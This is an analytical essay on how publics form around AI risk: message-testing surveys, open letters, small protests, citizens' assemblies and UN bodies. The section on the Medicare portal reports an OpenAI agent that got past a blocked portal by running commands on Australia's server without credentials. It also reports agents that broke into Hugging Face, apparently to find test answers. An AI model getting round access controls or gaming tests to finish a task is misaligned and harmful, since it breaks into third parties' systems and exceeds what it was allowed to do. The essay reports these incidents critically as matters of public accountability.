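The evidence is thinnest on what people would do. These AI surveys show that many people would welcome a rule on AI, but they reveal very little about what people would give up to get one. Gallup asked people whether they would give 1 per cent of their income to fight global warming, and the AI surveys have no comparable figure.

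### Jobs, children and extinction

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) set out to find which warnings would make people act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and extinction. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans each answered 15 online questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time.

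Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Extinction came last overall, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of the six.

This method only compares messages with each other. A person who would be persuaded by all 18, or by none, still has to name a worst one every time. The method also relies on people's own predictions, and nobody checked whether they later signed anything. Each theme had only three messages, and one about a chatbot therapist did so badly that it accounted for all of the mental health theme's poor average.

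Trippenbach and his colleagues are campaigners who work for the Seismic Foundation, the communications agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They write openly that the public needs to be mobilised to demand regulation, and they believe the danger of extinction is real. They had good reason to get the answer right, since the wrong message would waste a campaign's money. But Seismic's earlier survey had already pointed them towards jobs and relationships, so their test of the idea wasn't independent.

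Their figures on internet searches support the general conclusion. Few people searched for "AI extinction" even after famous scientists warned of it. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported the suicide of a teenager, Adam Raine, and the lawsuit that followed. People evidently respond more to harm done to a particular person than to an argument about the future.

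People may still not respond politically. In focus groups, they cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own job with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Like Dewey's indebted farmers, they knew they had a problem but hadn't traced it to anything they could change together.

A public that forms around jobs or children may also have different goals from the people who helped form it. A tax on automation or an age limit for chatbots might satisfy its members even if developers kept building the systems that worry Seismic. Similarly, in 1963 governments satisfied many parents by moving bomb tests underground without ending them.

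### Who has signed

Most of the organised activity has been open letters, several of them signed by people who build AI. The best known is the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence from 2023 that puts the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It does not call for action by anyone in particular. The organisers wanted to create common knowledge, so that experts who worried privately would find out how many others did too.

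In September 2025, more than 200 scientists, politicians and others signed a letter calling on governments to agree on "red lines" by the end of 2026, such as a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons. Some employees of AI companies signed it, but Jackson (2025), in *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It's Too Late*, points out that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who had both signed an earlier statement in 2023, did not. She notes that the 2025 letter, unlike the 2023 statement, asked for binding rules.

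The following month, the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and the public strongly supported it. Anyone could sign online, so the letter was open to the whole exposed population, and more than 100,000 people signed. But signing takes only a minute and doesn't put the signatories in touch with each other.

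The institute then tried to involve organisations that already had members. In January 2026, it brought about 90 political and community leaders to a hotel in New Orleans and deliberately left out the industry. Attack of the Fanboy's *Progressive activists and MAGA figures met in secret over AI fears* lists supporters of the resulting Pro-Human AI Declaration, including the American Federation of Teachers, the Writers Guild and the Congress of Christian Leaders. Individual signatories ranged from Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon to Susan Rice, a former national security adviser. According to The News International's *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), its supporters want people to be able to shut AI systems down, the race for superintelligence to stop, and companies to be legally liable.

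Unions and churches have offices, newsletters and people who turn up to meetings, so they could help organise people around AI, as experienced petitioners did for Japan's campaign against hydrogen bombs. But most of these organisations are American, so their agreement shows only that AI can unite people who normally oppose each other within one country, not that it can unite people across borders.

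All 1,171 signatories of the July letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) were employees of leading AI companies. They asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They warned that AI systems might soon do AI research themselves and improve faster than people could understand or control. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, were among the signatories, and that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter.

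The employees said they asked a government to help restrain them because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The students in Barrett and Dannenberg's game were in a similar position when they didn't know the threshold. The employees wanted an option to slow down and didn't ask for an immediate pause. They also disagreed about how it should work. One Google employee thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred having a plan to panicking.

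*Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the employees' letter, while Meta declined to comment. The producers of AI have organised quickly, while the rest of the exposed population has hardly organised at all. In climate politics, by contrast, the people who worked for the ruling in The Hague were mostly not the ones burning the most fuel. The AI employees aren't a public in Dewey's sense, because they take part in the risky activity themselves.

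### Who has marched

Street protests about AI have been small. About 400 people marched past the San Francisco offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 11 July 2026, according to Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026). The marchers, some of whom worked in AI, wanted the head of every major laboratory to promise to pause if all the others did. A similar protest in March drew nearly 200 people, and its organiser called it the biggest AI safety protest in American history. The 1982 march against nuclear weapons in New York was more than 2,000 times as large as the July march.

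About ten days after the July march, OpenAI admitted that its models had escaped from a test and hacked another company. The incident doesn't seem to have made the next protest much bigger. Mediafax's *„Extincția este pe masă”* reports that only dozens marched in San Francisco in September, asking the city to declare an emergency and calling for a global treaty, though the march was on a Thursday, when many people were at work. In London, more than 300 people marched in February and hundreds marched in November, according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*. These numbers suggest a committed group that isn't growing very fast.

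The marchers interviewed in London talked about human extinction, the theme that ranked last in the American message test. The two findings are compatible, because the few people willing to give up a weekend to march may be motivated by a concern that does not move most others. In a late 2025 article, the magazine New Humanist suggested that there had been so little protest partly because superintelligence, unlike nuclear war, promises extraordinary benefits.

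Citizens' assemblies have given randomly chosen people more time to think about AI. In 2024 the Belgian government, which then chaired the EU's Council, asked 60 residents to spend three weekends discussing what Europe should do about AI. In 2023 Meta worked with Stanford University to hold discussions among about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States on how chatbots should behave. Meta's forum was international, but Meta produces the technology, chose the subject and was free to ignore the answers.

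| Action | Who took part | Whom they addressed |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, 2023 | Experts and producers | Nobody in particular |
| Red lines, 2025 | Mainly experts and politicians, with some producers | Governments |
| Ban on superintelligence, 2025 | Experts, celebrities and anyone who wished to sign | Governments and developers |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration, 2026 | Unions, churches and campaigners, without the industry | Governments and developers |
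| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | Producers | The United States government |
| Marches, 2026 | Members of the exposed population, including some AI workers | Heads of AI companies, a city government and possible parties to a treaty |
| Citizens' assemblies | Randomly chosen members of the exposed population | Whoever had invited them |

### An agent at the Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI was testing an AI agent, a system that carries out a task by itself, for example by visiting websites and running programs. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending, and the agent tried to get figures from a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance. When the portal blocked access to some of the information, the agent found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read parts of internal files and settings, and created a small test file.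 OpenAI later found no evidence that the agent had seen any patient's records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* dates the breach to between 4 and 5 am on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in California). Nobody in Australia noticed. In July, other OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to find the answers to a test. OpenAI then searched its records of earlier runs, and by 12 August its security team had written up the Medicare incident.

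Four more weeks passed before OpenAI told anybody in Australia. On 10 September it emailed an inbox that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, keeps for tips from the public. Staff read the email the next afternoon. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September, rated the incident "low" in impact and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard about it on 19 September.

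By then, some officials were worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government did. The agency's head of information security wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything "without mutual agreement". The portal had already been offline for three days, so secrecy was no longer needed to protect an open security hole, which is often a good reason for governments to keep quiet. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told Australians about the breach at a press conference in New York on 24 September, 97 days after it happened.

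Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Albanese said the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", while his deputy stressed that the impact was minor. The government set up a taskforce. On 6 October a parliamentary committee already studying AI questioned OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, in Sydney, and he began with an apology. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Altman had declined to appear.

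Kwon said OpenAI had wanted to understand the facts before telling anyone, but now accepted that it should have given partial information sooner. He agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI hadn't sent the email. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that OpenAI had since told New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours.

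In late November, at Senator Fatima Payman's request, the Australian government made public almost 100 pages of emails and text messages between officials. The affair gave the government another reason to introduce an AI safety law, which it plans to do in 2027.

### A national public for an international problem

People outside Australia were affected too. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents in which its agents did things nobody intended. These organisations had a common interest in controlling how OpenAI tested its agents. But OpenAI presumably wrote to each of them separately, so only OpenAI had the whole list, whereas the fishermen's unions on the river could see which other towns had dead fish.

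The Australians acted as a national public, through ministers, a parliamentary committee and newspapers that already existed to serve them. They also reacted as Australians, because Medicare is a trusted national institution and a foreign company's software had broken into it. Kenya's public broadcaster, KBC, carried the story, so people outside Australia could follow it. But Kwon did not have to apologise to a committee in their own parliament unless it invited him.

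There is little evidence that the breach created the concern. In August, before the public knew about the portal, a JWS Research survey found that 44 per cent of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17 per cent as an opportunity. The breach gave existing institutions a specific company to question about a failure that needed correcting.

Kwon told the committee that OpenAI wanted lawmakers and "democratic societies" to have a say in how AI develops. Australians could question OpenAI at the hearing, and they can pass laws about what it does in Australia, but they have no vote on training and testing. OpenAI makes those decisions in San Francisco under American law. Kwon said that safety would take a collective effort by like-minded countries.

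Australians also depended on OpenAI to find out what had happened. The parents in St. Louis could send their children's teeth to a laboratory independent of the bomb makers and the army. The Australian agency could examine its own server, but it needed OpenAI's email to know there was anything to look for, and only OpenAI had the records showing what the agent had been trying to do.

### Officials for a wider public

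In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly set up two bodies that might serve people in all countries: the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 members, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027.

The panel could help people trace harms to their sources, since most countries can't afford to study the most advanced systems themselves. It has warned that safeguards can't keep up with AI capabilities. But it can't order companies to hand over records, so the panel's reports will depend heavily on what developers choose to reveal. The Dialogue lets governments with no AI industry speak to those that have one, but neither body can stop anyone from training a system.

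The UN Security Council has more power, because its decisions can bind every state. The Associated Press reported that Altman and Amodei briefed the council in September 2026. They know more than most people about what their companies are building, but are also among the people a public would want to control. The council would have trouble restraining them, because the United States and China, where the leading developers are based, can each veto its decisions.

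The American and Chinese governments could do more by themselves. Axios reported in the same month that Washington had announced a channel with Beijing for dealing with AI incidents. The channel might keep either government from mistaking a runaway AI agent for an attack by the other. If it led to limits on AI developers, people in Kenya and Australia would be safer even though they had no part in the talks, just as the 1963 nuclear test ban made most of the world safer without its taking part in the negotiations.

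But the two governments don't yet seem to agree that they have a common problem. Social Europe reports that when Amodei proposed in September that companies and countries coordinate to slow down, Trump rejected new restrictions because he thought they would help China, and Chinese officials described the proposal as an American attempt to hold their country back. Ordinary people may share some of this rivalry. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reports that clear majorities in 11 of the 15 countries Public First polled thought China was now ahead. People who see AI as a race can treat any limit as a risk of falling behind.

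### The five conditions

| Condition | Australia after the Medicare breach | The world, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious indirect consequences | Indirect, but minor on this occasion | Serious for some people already; a catastrophe is only feared |
| Perception | Strong, but only after the government's announcement | Widespread concern, though many people in poorer countries have heard nothing about AI |
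| Tracing to the source | Clear, thanks to the company's own records | Clear for incidents that companies report, disputed for lost jobs and future catastrophes |
| Communication among the affected | Good, through newspapers and parliament | Good among experts and AI employees, poor among everyone else |
| Agencies able to act | Ministers, a cyber security agency and a committee, with no dedicated AI safety law | A scientific panel and a forum for talks, with no power over developers |

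Public perception of the danger from AI is further along than one might expect, given that nobody has experienced its worst forms, but it is rather shallow. *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey et al., 2025) reports that two-thirds of the people in its global study used AI regularly, but about half didn't feel that they understood it or knew when and how it was being used. Someone who doesn't know that an AI system rejected her loan application can't know that she is in the same position as the others it rejected.

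Better incident reporting could improve tracing and communication. The Australian government is considering a rule that would make companies report AI-related cyber security incidents, and OpenAI says it would welcome one. If the reports went only to the government, Australia would be better protected, but its officials would still not know who else had received a similar email. Governments could share the reports and publish them once the victims had repaired their systems. The hundred or so organisations on OpenAI's list could then find one another.
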